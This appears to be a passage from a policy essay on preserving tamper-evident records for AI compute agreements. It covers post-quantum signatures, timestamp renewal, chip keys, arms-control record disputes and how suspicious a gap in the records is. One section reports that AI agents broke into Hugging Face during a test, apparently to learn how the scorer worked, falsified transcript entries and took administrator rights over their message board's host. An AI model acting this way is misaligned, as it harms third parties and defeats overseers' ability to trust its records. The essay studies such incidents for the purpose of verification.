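The new algorithm doesn't break the ML-KEM or ML-DSA standards. Both keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, and the algorithm slows down steeply as components are added. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Anthropic reported no faster attack with ordinary computers, and no faster quantum attack on lattices without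 the extra structure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now.

The result is more worrying for a record that has to last 20 years. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect the attack to improve soon, but it doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. Anthropic says its findings lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

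On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA explained that AI developers had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) judged in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms.

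It was unclear at first whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers, but the NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged and told operators to find and remove several older methods. Valsorda, a cryptographer, inferred from the list of methods to remove that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). These include P-256, which many websites use for signatures. He considered ML-DSA sound, and RSA and 384-bit curves possible stopgaps.

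This is an inference from what the NSA listed. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't describe the listed methods as broken, and that the NSA had not approved any of them for national security systems. The NSA had already dropped P-256 in 2015 without anyone confirming an attack, though Xataka notes that this doesn't explain why EdDSA, another elliptic-curve method, is on the list now. A day after the warning, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting certification authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Martin (2026) reports in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google did not explain why it had singled out P-256.

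In a later joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the government's announcement referred to these discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. They are keeping their methods secret and have not said which algorithms are affected.

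Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has not received the details either. It understands that there has been substantial progress in attacking at least one widely used system with ordinary computers, and its engineers assume that a well-resourced state might now be able to break such a system. That danger is remote for most website visitors, but it is greater for records under an arms control or AI treaty, because well-resourced states are the most likely to forge them.

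### Which proofs are most exposed?

| Type of proof | What a forger has to do | Position in December 2026 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic-curve signature | Calculate the secret key from a point on a curve | A large quantum computer would break it; Valsorda suspects that ordinary ones may | 64 bytes |
| 3,072-bit RSA signature | Find the factors of a very large number | A large quantum computer would break it; the NSA suggests it as a stopgap | 384 bytes |
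| Lattice signature (ML-DSA) | Solve a structured lattice problem | No practical attack; some loss of long-term confidence | 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes |
| Hash-based signature (SLH-DSA) | Defeat a hash function | No practical attack | 8 to 50 kilobytes |
| Plain hash (SHA-256) | Find another file with the same hash | No practical attack, but it doesn't show who wrote the file | 32 bytes |

Hash-based signatures rely on hash functions instead of factoring, elliptic curves or lattices. In the simplest version, the signer creates two secret random numbers for each binary digit of a file's hash and publishes the hashes of all these numbers. To sign the file, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the digit is 0 or 1. A forger would have to work out the unrevealed numbers from their hashes. Each set of numbers can safely sign only one file, so modern versions join many sets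 in a Merkle tree.

The large size of these signatures hardly matters for a developer that signs four reports a year, though it is a burden for a website that sends one with every connection. Even at 50 kilobytes each, the developer's signatures would take up only 4 megabytes after 20 years.

Hash functions also become less secure over time. Researchers produced two different files with the same MD5 hash in 2004, 12 years after the function's publication, and did the same with SHA-1 in 2017, after 22 years. Both times, they created the two files together. Matching a file that somebody else has already fixed is much harder, and nobody has published a practical way to do it even for MD5. The hash of an honest developer's report from January 2027 would therefore probably still prove that the report was unchanged after the first successful attack on the hash function. A dishonest developer that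 discovered the attack early would benefit more, because it could have prepared two reports with the same hash before making the deposit.

People can easily forget to add the random string that protects hashed content from guessing. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that on 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's unpublished lattice paper without one. Someone had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning.

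### Renewing the proof before it fails

A custodian can protect an old signature by having it time-stamped again with a newer algorithm. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described the idea in 1992, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, standardized it as the Evidence Record Syntax in 2007.

When only the timestamp's signature is weakening, the custodian hashes the old timestamp and sends the hash to a service that uses a stronger signature. The service signs the hash together with the current date. The new timestamp proves that the old one existed before anyone could forge it. The custodian doesn't need the report for this step, and one new timestamp can cover a Merkle tree of old ones.

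When the hash function is weakening, the custodian has to return to the original file. It hashes the report with a new function, does the same with all the earlier timestamps, and combines the two results:

new value = H_new(H_new(report), H_new(earlier timestamps))

A service then time-stamps the new value. Reading our developer's 840 gigabytes of utilisation data from one ordinary drive takes a little over an hour. A thousand snapshots of its model take up about 7 petabytes, and reading them at 10 gigabytes per second takes eight days. A custodian that has deleted the files and kept only their hashes can't do this kind of renewal.

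Renewal also has to happen in time, but the discoveries of 2026 show that the first people to find a weakness may keep the details secret. It is therefore safer to sign each report with two algorithms based on unrelated mathematics, such as ML-DSA and a hash-based signature, and to reject any report unless both signatures are valid. CIRG encourages such combinations. If each algorithm had a 20% chance of failing before anyone could renew the proof, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 4%. But both signatures may cover the same hash of the report, so the developer should also use two hash functions with different designs, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3.

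The custodian can also store the hash where nobody can rewrite it. A hash printed in a newspaper needs no signature, and Surety, the company Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing one every week in the *New York Times* in 1995. Rival states could each keep the other's hashes in their national archives. Old copies of a transparency log would also help, because a report forged later and backdated to January 2027 would be missing from them.

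### One compute report from 2026 to 2046

Suppose the developer completes the report for the last quarter of 2026 in January 2027. It signs the report with both ML-DSA and a hash-based signature, but the time-stamping service still uses RSA. The federal timetable allows this for a while. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies have until the end of 2031 to introduce post-quantum signatures on their most important systems, and until 2035 for the rest. The later failures in this timeline are invented.

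| Year | Event | What the custodians do |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The developer completes the report | Get an RSA timestamp for the report |
| 2031 | The service introduces ML-DSA | Time-stamp the RSA timestamp with ML-DSA |
| 2034 | Researchers break RSA | Nothing, because the 2031 timestamp protects the old one |
| 2037 | The developer goes bankrupt | Transfer its copy and its duties to the named successor |
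| 2039 | A better attack casts doubt on ML-DSA | Time-stamp the 2031 timestamp with a hash-based signature |
| 2043 | SHA-256 shows signs of weakness | Rehash the report and all the timestamps, then time-stamp the result |
| 2046 | A regulator questions a model built on the 2026 weights | Hand over the report and its timestamps |

The regulator starts with the newest timestamp, which shows that the report and the older timestamps existed in 2043, before anyone could break SHA-256. The 2039 timestamp shows that the 2031 one existed while ML-DSA was still secure, and the 2031 timestamp does the same for the original timestamp. The original timestamp then dates the report to January 2027.

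Now suppose the custodians forget the renewal in 2031. After 2034, anyone who can break RSA can forge a timestamp from January 2027. The custodians notice in 2035, get an ML-DSA timestamp for the report, and make every later renewal on time. In 2046, the timestamps prove only that the report existed by 2035. The developer could have rewritten it at any time between 2027 and 2035, perhaps after a new law in 2029 gave it a reason to lie. Its own signatures don't help, because it could have signed the new version too. The missed renewal would have taken seconds, and no later timestamp can make up for it. But if the hash had also appeared in a newspaper in January 2027, a library copy could still prove the date.

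Linking quarterly reports gives some protection if someone forgets to renew a timestamp. If each link also covers the previous report's timestamp, the first report to get an ML-DSA timestamp protects all the earlier ones. In this example, the developer stops reporting in 2037, and someone else has to take over the renewals then.

### Keys fixed in chips

Custodians can replace the algorithms in their own software, but a chip that signs statements about its work uses a secret key the manufacturer built into the hardware. Nvidia's H100 has a 384-bit elliptic-curve key of this kind. Mozilla doesn't believe 384-bit curves are at immediate risk, but a large quantum computer would break them. The NSA warns that such built-in protections may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

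If someone breaks this type of signature in 2029, they can forge chip receipts for any date, including October 2026. The genuine 2026 receipts will remain good evidence if the verifier had each day's receipts time-stamped with a post-quantum signature as they arrived. The chips don't need new keys for this.

Timestamps can't help if someone forges the manufacturer's signature on the chips' firmware. Each chip checks updates against a built-in public key, so with a forged signature the developer could install firmware that reports idle time during a training run. The chip's own signatures on those false reports would still be valid. If our developer used its chips from 2026 until 2031 and the manufacturer's signature scheme were broken in 2029, a verifier couldn't rely on the chips' receipts for about the last two years and would need power meters and network taps instead.

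New devices can avoid the problem. Android 17, for example, is adding quantum-resistant signatures to protect a phone's startup process, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026). For older equipment, the NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that owners can't fix immediately, and planning to replace hardware where necessary. Its statement, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), warns that buying devices without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement". Replacing our developer's 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, so an agreement that relies on chip receipts should specify the signature algorithms before companies buy the chips.

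## What happens when records are missing or disputed?

When the regulator opens our developer's archive in 2031, the job logs for three weeks of October 2026 may be missing, or they may not match the electricity company's readings. The developer might also disown its compute report, claiming someone forged it after the signature scheme failed. Weapons inspectors have dealt with missing and disputed records since the early 1990s, with very different results in North Korea, South Africa and Iraq.

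### North Korea's 1992 declaration

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect in April 1992, and on 4 May the country submitted an initial report on its nuclear material. It declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990, and it showed inspectors the plutonium and liquid waste it said came from that operation. The inspectors took samples. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to emerge in July. The plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste.

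Inspectors can check an old production record against samples because plutonium changes in predictable ways. Its mixture of isotopes, which are versions of an element with different atomic weights, depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium at about 5% a year. Separation removes the americium, so the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 in a sample shows when the plutonium was last purified. About 9% of the plutonium-241 will have decayed after two years, and about 14% after three. An operator can easily rewrite a logbook, but would have to process the plutonium again to change this ratio.

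The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium it left out. To find out, the IAEA asked for historical operating records, waste disposal records, and samples from two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. One was a building with an underground level that officials had not seen on a brief visit in September 1992. The IAEA's director general noted that the other had been covered and landscaped that autumn. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party (the United States had supplied satellite images). The IAEA concluded that it could not rule out additional plutonium, whether grams or kilograms.

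In its own account, North Korea (DPRK, 1995) blamed a calculation error by the IAEA and a solution from a basic plutonium experiment that had ended up in the waste tank. The IAEA could have tested this explanation against the missing records and the waste, but without them the dispute never ended. Ten years after North Korea's declaration, the agency still could not verify that it was correct and complete (IAEA, *Report by the Director General*, 2002). The cryptographic escrow later proposed for North Korea could commit it to a new declaration in advance, but could not replace operating records from 1990.

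### South Africa's dismantled weapons

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then dismantled them in secret. By 6 September 1991, it had melted down all the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had produced it. The country's safeguards agreement took effect ten days later, and President de Klerk waited until March 1993 to announce that the weapons had existed. Inspectors therefore never saw a weapon, and had to work out whether South Africa had declared all its weapons-grade uranium.

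They started with uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. All the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must end up in the product, the waste or the losses. For example, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium contain about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If a plant's records show 5 kilograms of 90% enriched product and 995 kilograms of waste at 0.2%, they account for only 6.5 kilograms of uranium-235. The missing 0.6 kilograms could be in the pipes or in an undeclared store.

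In 1992, the inspectors found apparent discrepancies of this kind at two plants. South Africa had offered the operating records of its pilot plant. The IAEA (1992) welcomed them but didn't consider them sufficient on their own, so the inspectors also visited facilities and questioned staff. Over the following year, they went back through many thousands of records of the plant's operation and shutdowns. South Africa supplied copies of several thousand of these, some original documents, and technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), this work greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant, and the agency found it reasonable to conclude that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made.

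The inspectors could also compare two sets of records. The Atomic Energy Corporation had supplied the uranium to Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the weapons, and both had recorded the transfers. The audit showed that Armscor had returned all of it. A regulator could compare a cloud provider's records with an AI developer's in the same way.

Neither organisation had recorded transfers of natural and depleted uranium to the weapons programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. Nobody had documented the dismantling of the first demonstration device. In the week before the announcement, South Africa destroyed most of the programme's classified documents. These gaps did less damage than they could have, because the inspectors' main question was about highly enriched uranium and those records had survived. The IAEA also credits South Africa's cooperation and openness,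 which North Korea did not offer.

The inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining archive of the weapons programme after three months, since it could help someone else build a bomb. This was sensible, but nobody can now repeat the whole check. A regulator that has finished examining a dangerous model's weights may face the same choice.

### Iraq's unrecorded destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes and destroy the weapons under supervision. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was to verify this. Iraq instead declared part of its stock and destroyed much of the rest in secret that summer. UNSCOM (1999) reported that Iraq had acknowledged limiting its disclosures in 1991 to keep substantial prohibited weapons.

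In March 1992, Iraq told UNSCOM about the secret destruction, but it had almost no evidence to prove it. In a 1997 letter quoted in UNSCOM (1998), Iraq said it had kept no written or visual records because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". Iraq had also hidden some equipment, which it said it destroyed later. This made its account of the rest hard to believe, even if it was true.

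Physical traces settled part of the dispute. Inspectors dug up missile fragments, compared the serial numbers with Soviet delivery records, and by 1999 had accounted for all but two of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. Accounting for chemical and biological agents was much harder. If someone pours a liquid into the ground, a chemist may still detect it years later but can't easily measure how much there was. The Project on Defense Alternatives lists about 1.6 tons of the nerve agent VX among the items whose destruction inspectors never verified. Two Iraqi accounts of the war with Iran also differed by 6,526 aerial bombs.

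UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, recalled that many inspectors and Security Council members had expected the work to take perhaps a year. UNMOVIC carried out more than 550 inspections between November 2002 and early 2003, but the old questions remained unresolved for lack of documents, witnesses or physical evidence, according to a report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) was still 173 pages long two weeks before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq.

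The 2003 invasion of Iraq gave the US-led Iraq Survey Group access to the sites and the people. The group found no stockpiles, and in 2004 it concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The records were missing because of a real violation, but their absence was poor evidence that Iraq still had weapons in 2003.

Filming each demolition in 1991, listing the serial numbers and having a few outside witnesses present might have prevented much of this. Destruction needs a record at least as much as production does, because afterwards there may be nothing left to inspect. The same applies when our developer scraps its chips or deletes a model as promised.

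### The logs of the Hugging Face attack

An old AI chip has no isotopes that reveal what it computed. Model weights are the closest equivalent to the North Korean samples, because they depend on the data, settings and hardware that produced them, but investigators often have only logs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Both companies kept records, and the case shows how much investigators can learn from logs.

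| Evidence | Who supplied it | What it established | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from a sandbox the agents used, matched with Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July | The agents' reasons, which Hugging Face had to infer |
| Copy of a message board that the agents shared | OpenAI | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent by other routes |
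| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Exact times of most actions; small parts of most transcripts |
| The main model involved | Nobody, since OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access | Nothing | Tests of how the model behaves in similar situations |

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion while the company was still assessing whether it had affected customers' data. In a later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Based on the agents' recorded reasoning, outside researchers invited in by OpenAI instead thought the main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to METR's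 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Records of actions were enough to show what happened to Hugging Face, but investigating the motive required records that only OpenAI had.

OpenAI also chose what the researchers saw. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The new set partly overlapped with the first. To test whether it was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though parts of those agents' activity were missing.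 The test worked because the messages and transcripts were separate records. A regulator could similarly pick entries from customers' bills and look for them in a developer's job log.

METR found that the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were small, obvious trials, but METR couldn't rule out a more skilful falsification that was harder to notice. The agents had also gained administrator rights over a system that hosted the message board by 19 July, one day before OpenAI made the copy. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. If OpenAI had sent hashes of the messages to an outside server as the agents wrote them, the researchers could have ruled out later edits.

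OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions in advance. These limits excluded earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and the compromise of its own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR stated that no redaction removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings the same day. The researchers had not seen those findings beforehand and did not check them.

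The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, for a thorough investigation, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the outside researchers spoke with nine staff researchers and had access to most of the relevant transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and could check only selected passages themselves. They couldn't run the main model, and their investigation didn't cover how the behaviour originated in training.

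### Orders to preserve evidence

On 3 August, three weeks after the attack, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to take immediate steps to preserve 11 categories of material (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These include everything about the intrusion, OpenAI's discovery of it, the unreleased model and any earlier unauthorised access by its agents. They also include staff complaints about safeguards and notes that agents apparently left for future versions of themselves. The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to "spoliation sanctions", court penalties for losing or destroying evidence.

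Although a letter like this is not a court order, US law requires a company to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and OpenAI could hardly deny expecting one after receiving the letter. This duty can cover records that no AI law requires a company to keep. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

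The request can protect only what still existed on 3 August, and automatic resets had already erased parts of some of the agents' transcripts. It also leaves OpenAI in sole charge of the evidence. The attorneys general didn't ask for hashes of the preserved files or for a copy outside the company. Either would have made it easier to show later that nobody had changed the files.

Preservation can also go too far. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. It objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to many millions of people not involved in the lawsuit. The order did not affect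 ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero-retention contracts.

A district judge upheld the order in June, but the parties later agreed to narrow it. From 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to keep new deleted chats, except from certain accounts the publishers identified, though it still had to keep what it had already saved. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. OpenAI had kept nearly everything for four and a half months, and the publishers got a large sample. A compute verifier would usually need even less, perhaps only traffic totals and a small random sample of chats.

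### How suspicious is a gap?

How strongly a missing record points to a violation depends on how often honest and dishonest parties lose records. Suppose 10% of developers break a compute limit, and records are missing for 5% of honest developers and 40% of violators. Among 1,000 developers there would be 100 violators, 40 of them with gaps, and 900 honest developers, 45 of them with gaps. Of the 85 developers with gaps, 40 are violators:

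probability of violation given a gap = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 47%

The gap raises the probability from 10% to 47%, so the developer is now a serious suspect but still slightly more likely to be honest. The result is very sensitive to the three assumptions:

| Change to one assumption | Probability of violation given a gap |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 1% of developers violate the limit | 7% |
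| 30% of developers violate the limit | 77% |
| 1% of honest developers have gaps | 82% |
| 20% of honest developers have gaps | 18% |
| 10% of violators have gaps | 18% |
| 80% of violators have gaps | 64% |

The factor a regulator can influence most is the share of honest developers with gaps in their records. If it sets clear rules and tests the archives every year, accidental losses should become rare, and the remaining gaps will be stronger evidence of dishonesty. A gap is much weaker evidence in the first years of a new rule, when many honest developers are still fixing their systems.

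The share of violators with gaps is the hardest to estimate, because the regulator knows only about the violators it has caught. Careful violators may forge complete records. If only 2% of violators had gaps, finding a gap would lower the probability of a violation from 10% to about 4%. Complete records are also weak evidence of honesty. Under the original assumptions, 60% of violators have no gaps, so a complete archive lowers the probability only from 10% to 6.6%.

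The regulator also has to be clear about which violation it is estimating. Iraq's lack of destruction records was closely connected with its 1991 violation, but treating that lack as near proof of weapons in 2003 meant assuming that a state without such weapons would almost certainly have had the records.

Other evidence can change this estimate substantially. Suppose the electricity company's readings show that our developer's building drew far less than full power during the missing weeks of October. If the chance of such readings is 60% for an honest developer and 10% for one that was running a secret training job, the probability of a violation falls from 47% to 13%. A second gap, for example in the cloud provider's bills, would raise it to 88%, but only if the two gaps had separate causes. If one failed storage system destroyed both sets of records, the second gap would barely change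 the probability.

### Procedures for settling a dispute

A 47% probability that our developer carried out a secret run isn't enough for a regulator to punish it, but is too high for the regulator to drop the matter. The regulator needs a procedure for getting more evidence, with a consequence known in advance if it gets none.

| Procedure | Who decides | Could it work between rival states? |
|---|---|---|
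| Request for clarification | The verifier, after an answer from the declaring party | Yes, with a deadline |
| Joint commission | Both parties, by agreement | Yes, though either can block a decision |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors, under rules fixed in advance | Yes, if both accept it in the treaty, but a state can still refuse entry |
| Adverse inference | A court | Rarely, because both states must accept the court's authority |
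| Penalty for the gap | A regulator, or a formula in the agreement | Yes, as an automatic formula |

A request for clarification takes little effort and should resolve most honest mistakes. The regulator could ask which jobs ran in the missing weeks, who deleted the logs, and what other records cover the period. It should get a signed answer before it shows the developer the power readings, so that the developer can't tailor its answer to them. The request also needs a deadline. The IAEA and North Korea discussed their inconsistencies from July 1992 until February 1993 without settling them.

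When a state finds a rival's answer unsatisfactory, it can raise the matter in a joint commission, where the two can talk privately before either makes a public accusation. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up under their 1972 arms control agreements. When the Soviet Union complained that American shelters over missile silos hid the silos from satellites, the United States eventually changed its practice. But a commission can't force anyone to concede. The United States raised concerns about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union didn't admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

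Challenge inspections are more intrusive. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the treaty's executive council can stop it. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a failed search would embarrass the accuser. The rules would need changes for AI. An inspected state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive, which is plenty of time to stop a training run and delete its logs. It may also log off its computers to protect secrets. An AI agreement should require the state to freeze and hash all logs within minutes of the request, even if the inspectors have to wait outside.

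North Korea's case shows what an agency can do when a state refuses an inspection. Under its agreement with the country, the IAEA could request a special inspection if the information it had was inadequate, and its board could demand urgent action without waiting for arbitration. The director general requested access on 9 February 1993, and the board backed him on 25 February. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons, and it referred the matter to the Security Council. Neither finding required proof that North Korea had hidden plutonium. An AI agreement could likewise let its members respond to a finding of "unable to verify", which they could establish from the missing records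 and the refusal alone.

Courts can draw an adverse inference, which means they assume the lost evidence would have harmed the party that lost it. US federal courts can do this for electronic records only if they find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the records. If an automatic clean-up deleted our developer's October logs, a court could order measures to repair the harm, but it couldn't presume that the logs showed a secret run. The court must also find that the developer had a duty to preserve the logs at the time.

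The International Court of Justice is even more cautious. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, over British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, it allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the area where direct proof might be found. But the court drew no conclusion against Britain from its refusal to produce its own naval orders. Both rival AI powers would also have to accept the court's jurisdiction, and neither is likely to let foreign judges examine its training logs.

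Penalizing missing logs regardless of the cause avoids the need to prove intent, but the fine must be large enough to deter deletion. Suppose a violation carries a fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation in California, and complete logs would expose it 80% of the time. Keeping the logs would then cost a violator $800,000 on average, so any smaller fine for missing logs would make deletion cheaper. With a fine at that level, an honest developer with a 5% risk of losing its logs would face an average cost of $40,000, which is a good reason to buy better storage. A heavy fine could also lead violators to forge records instead of deleting them, so the regulator would still need outside evidence.

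Countries can't easily fine each other, but they can agree in advance how to count missing data. US power plants already follow such a rule. When a plant's sulphur dioxide monitor fails, the plant must report a substitute figure, which is higher the less reliable the monitor has been. If the monitor has worked less than 80% of the time, the plant must report the maximum it could have emitted.

A compute agreement could count every unexplained chip-hour as training at 60% utilisation. One week of missing records for our developer's 100,000 chips would add 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to its total, and three weeks would add 1.08 × 10^26, which is over the limit. Later evidence, such as customers' bills, could reduce the amount added. An agreement between rival states could subtract that amount from the next year's compute allowance. Neither state would have to accuse the other of cheating, but they would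 need to agree on how many chips each one had.

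## Which agreements on frontier AI depend on kept records?

Counting every unexplained chip-hour as training makes sense when an agreement limits how much compute a state may use over time. If the agreement instead requires certain chips to stay switched off, a missing log from October 2026 hardly matters, because inspectors can check the chips today. Rules differ in how much they depend on records. If every record more than a month old disappeared, a verifier could no longer check some rules at all but could check others almost as well as before.

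The table ranks the main kinds of rule by how much they depend on kept records, starting with the most dependent. The suggested retention periods are based on what each rule measures.

| Rule | Record needed | Custodian | Retention period | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a model's cumulative training compute | Job logs and starting weights of every run behind the model | Developer, with hashes at a joint secretariat | As long as anyone builds on the model | Replay stored segments; count missing chip-hours as training |
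| Ban on undeclared large runs | Account of all chip-hours, chip registry | Developer and secretariat | As long as anyone could build on a hidden model | Power data, bills, former staff |
| Cap on the share of compute used for AI research | Database of workloads and their categories | Company, with hashes at an auditor | Ten years, in case the categories change | Staff interviews; count missing hours as research |
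| Minimum delay before deployment | Hash of the finished weights, test results, access logs | Developer and outside evaluator | Five years after release | Customers' bills and dated outputs |
| Advance notice of large runs | Signed notice and dated receipt | Both governments | As long as anyone uses the model | Live monitoring of later runs |
| Chips must stay at declared sites | First inventory, with serial numbers | Inspectors | Life of the chips | New count, compared with the manufacturer's sales |
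| Chips disabled or sites idle | Latest inspection report | Inspectors | Until the next inspection | Another inspection |

### Totals, shares and delays

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training. It sets the limits in FLOP, and verifiers would check them by tracking AI chips and their use. If such a limit counts all the computation that went into a model, as California's law does, a developer that loses the logs of one early run can no longer prove the total for that model or any later model built on it.

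The same proposal would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Compute records only weakly support a laboratory's claim that it does no such research, because testing a new training method may take just a few chips. The verifier would have to rely on emails, old versions of code and the memories of former staff.

The Institute for Progress, the think tank that wants the US government to coordinate a fully verifiable data centre, would rather redirect compute than limit it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the downsides, but they suggest that if it becomes necessary, governments should first define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would get incentives to shift resources from its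 riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster.

To check whether a company had shifted its resources, a verifier would need its workload records from before and after. Checking a cap on research compute also requires complete records. Suppose the cap is 15% over a year, and the developer loses one month of records. If research used 14% of its compute in the other eleven months, the share for the whole year could be anywhere from 12.8% to 21.2%.

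To check an agreement to delay deployment, a verifier needs to know when training ended and when the model was released. The release date is public, but only the developer knows when training ended. Suppose the rule requires six months between the two. If the developer deposits a hash of the finished weights on the day training ends, and the released weights have the same hash, a verifier can later prove that the weights were finished at least six months before release. Any fine-tuning in between changes the hash, so the rule has to specify whether the six months then start again. Internal use is harder to date because customers don't see it begin, so a verifier would need the company's access logs.

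### Rules that inspectors can check on site

Inspectors could start tracking AI chips almost immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of that work compares this to the visits under the START treaties on nuclear weapons. If the records were lost, inspectors could count again, but without the first inventory they wouldn't know how many chips were missing.

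A physical restriction can also replace a log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to customers, but not the constant exchange of data that a large training run needs. An inspector who confirms that the restriction is in place doesn't need to know what each chip computed. But if someone installs a faster cable in March and removes it in April, an inspector who arrives in May will see nothing wrong. To rule out such a temporary change, the inspector needs unbroken seals or video from those months.

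The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* recommends a package of this kind, made up of a chip registry and the conversion of data centres so that they can only run finished models. The group published a much larger proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to fear the other racing ahead.

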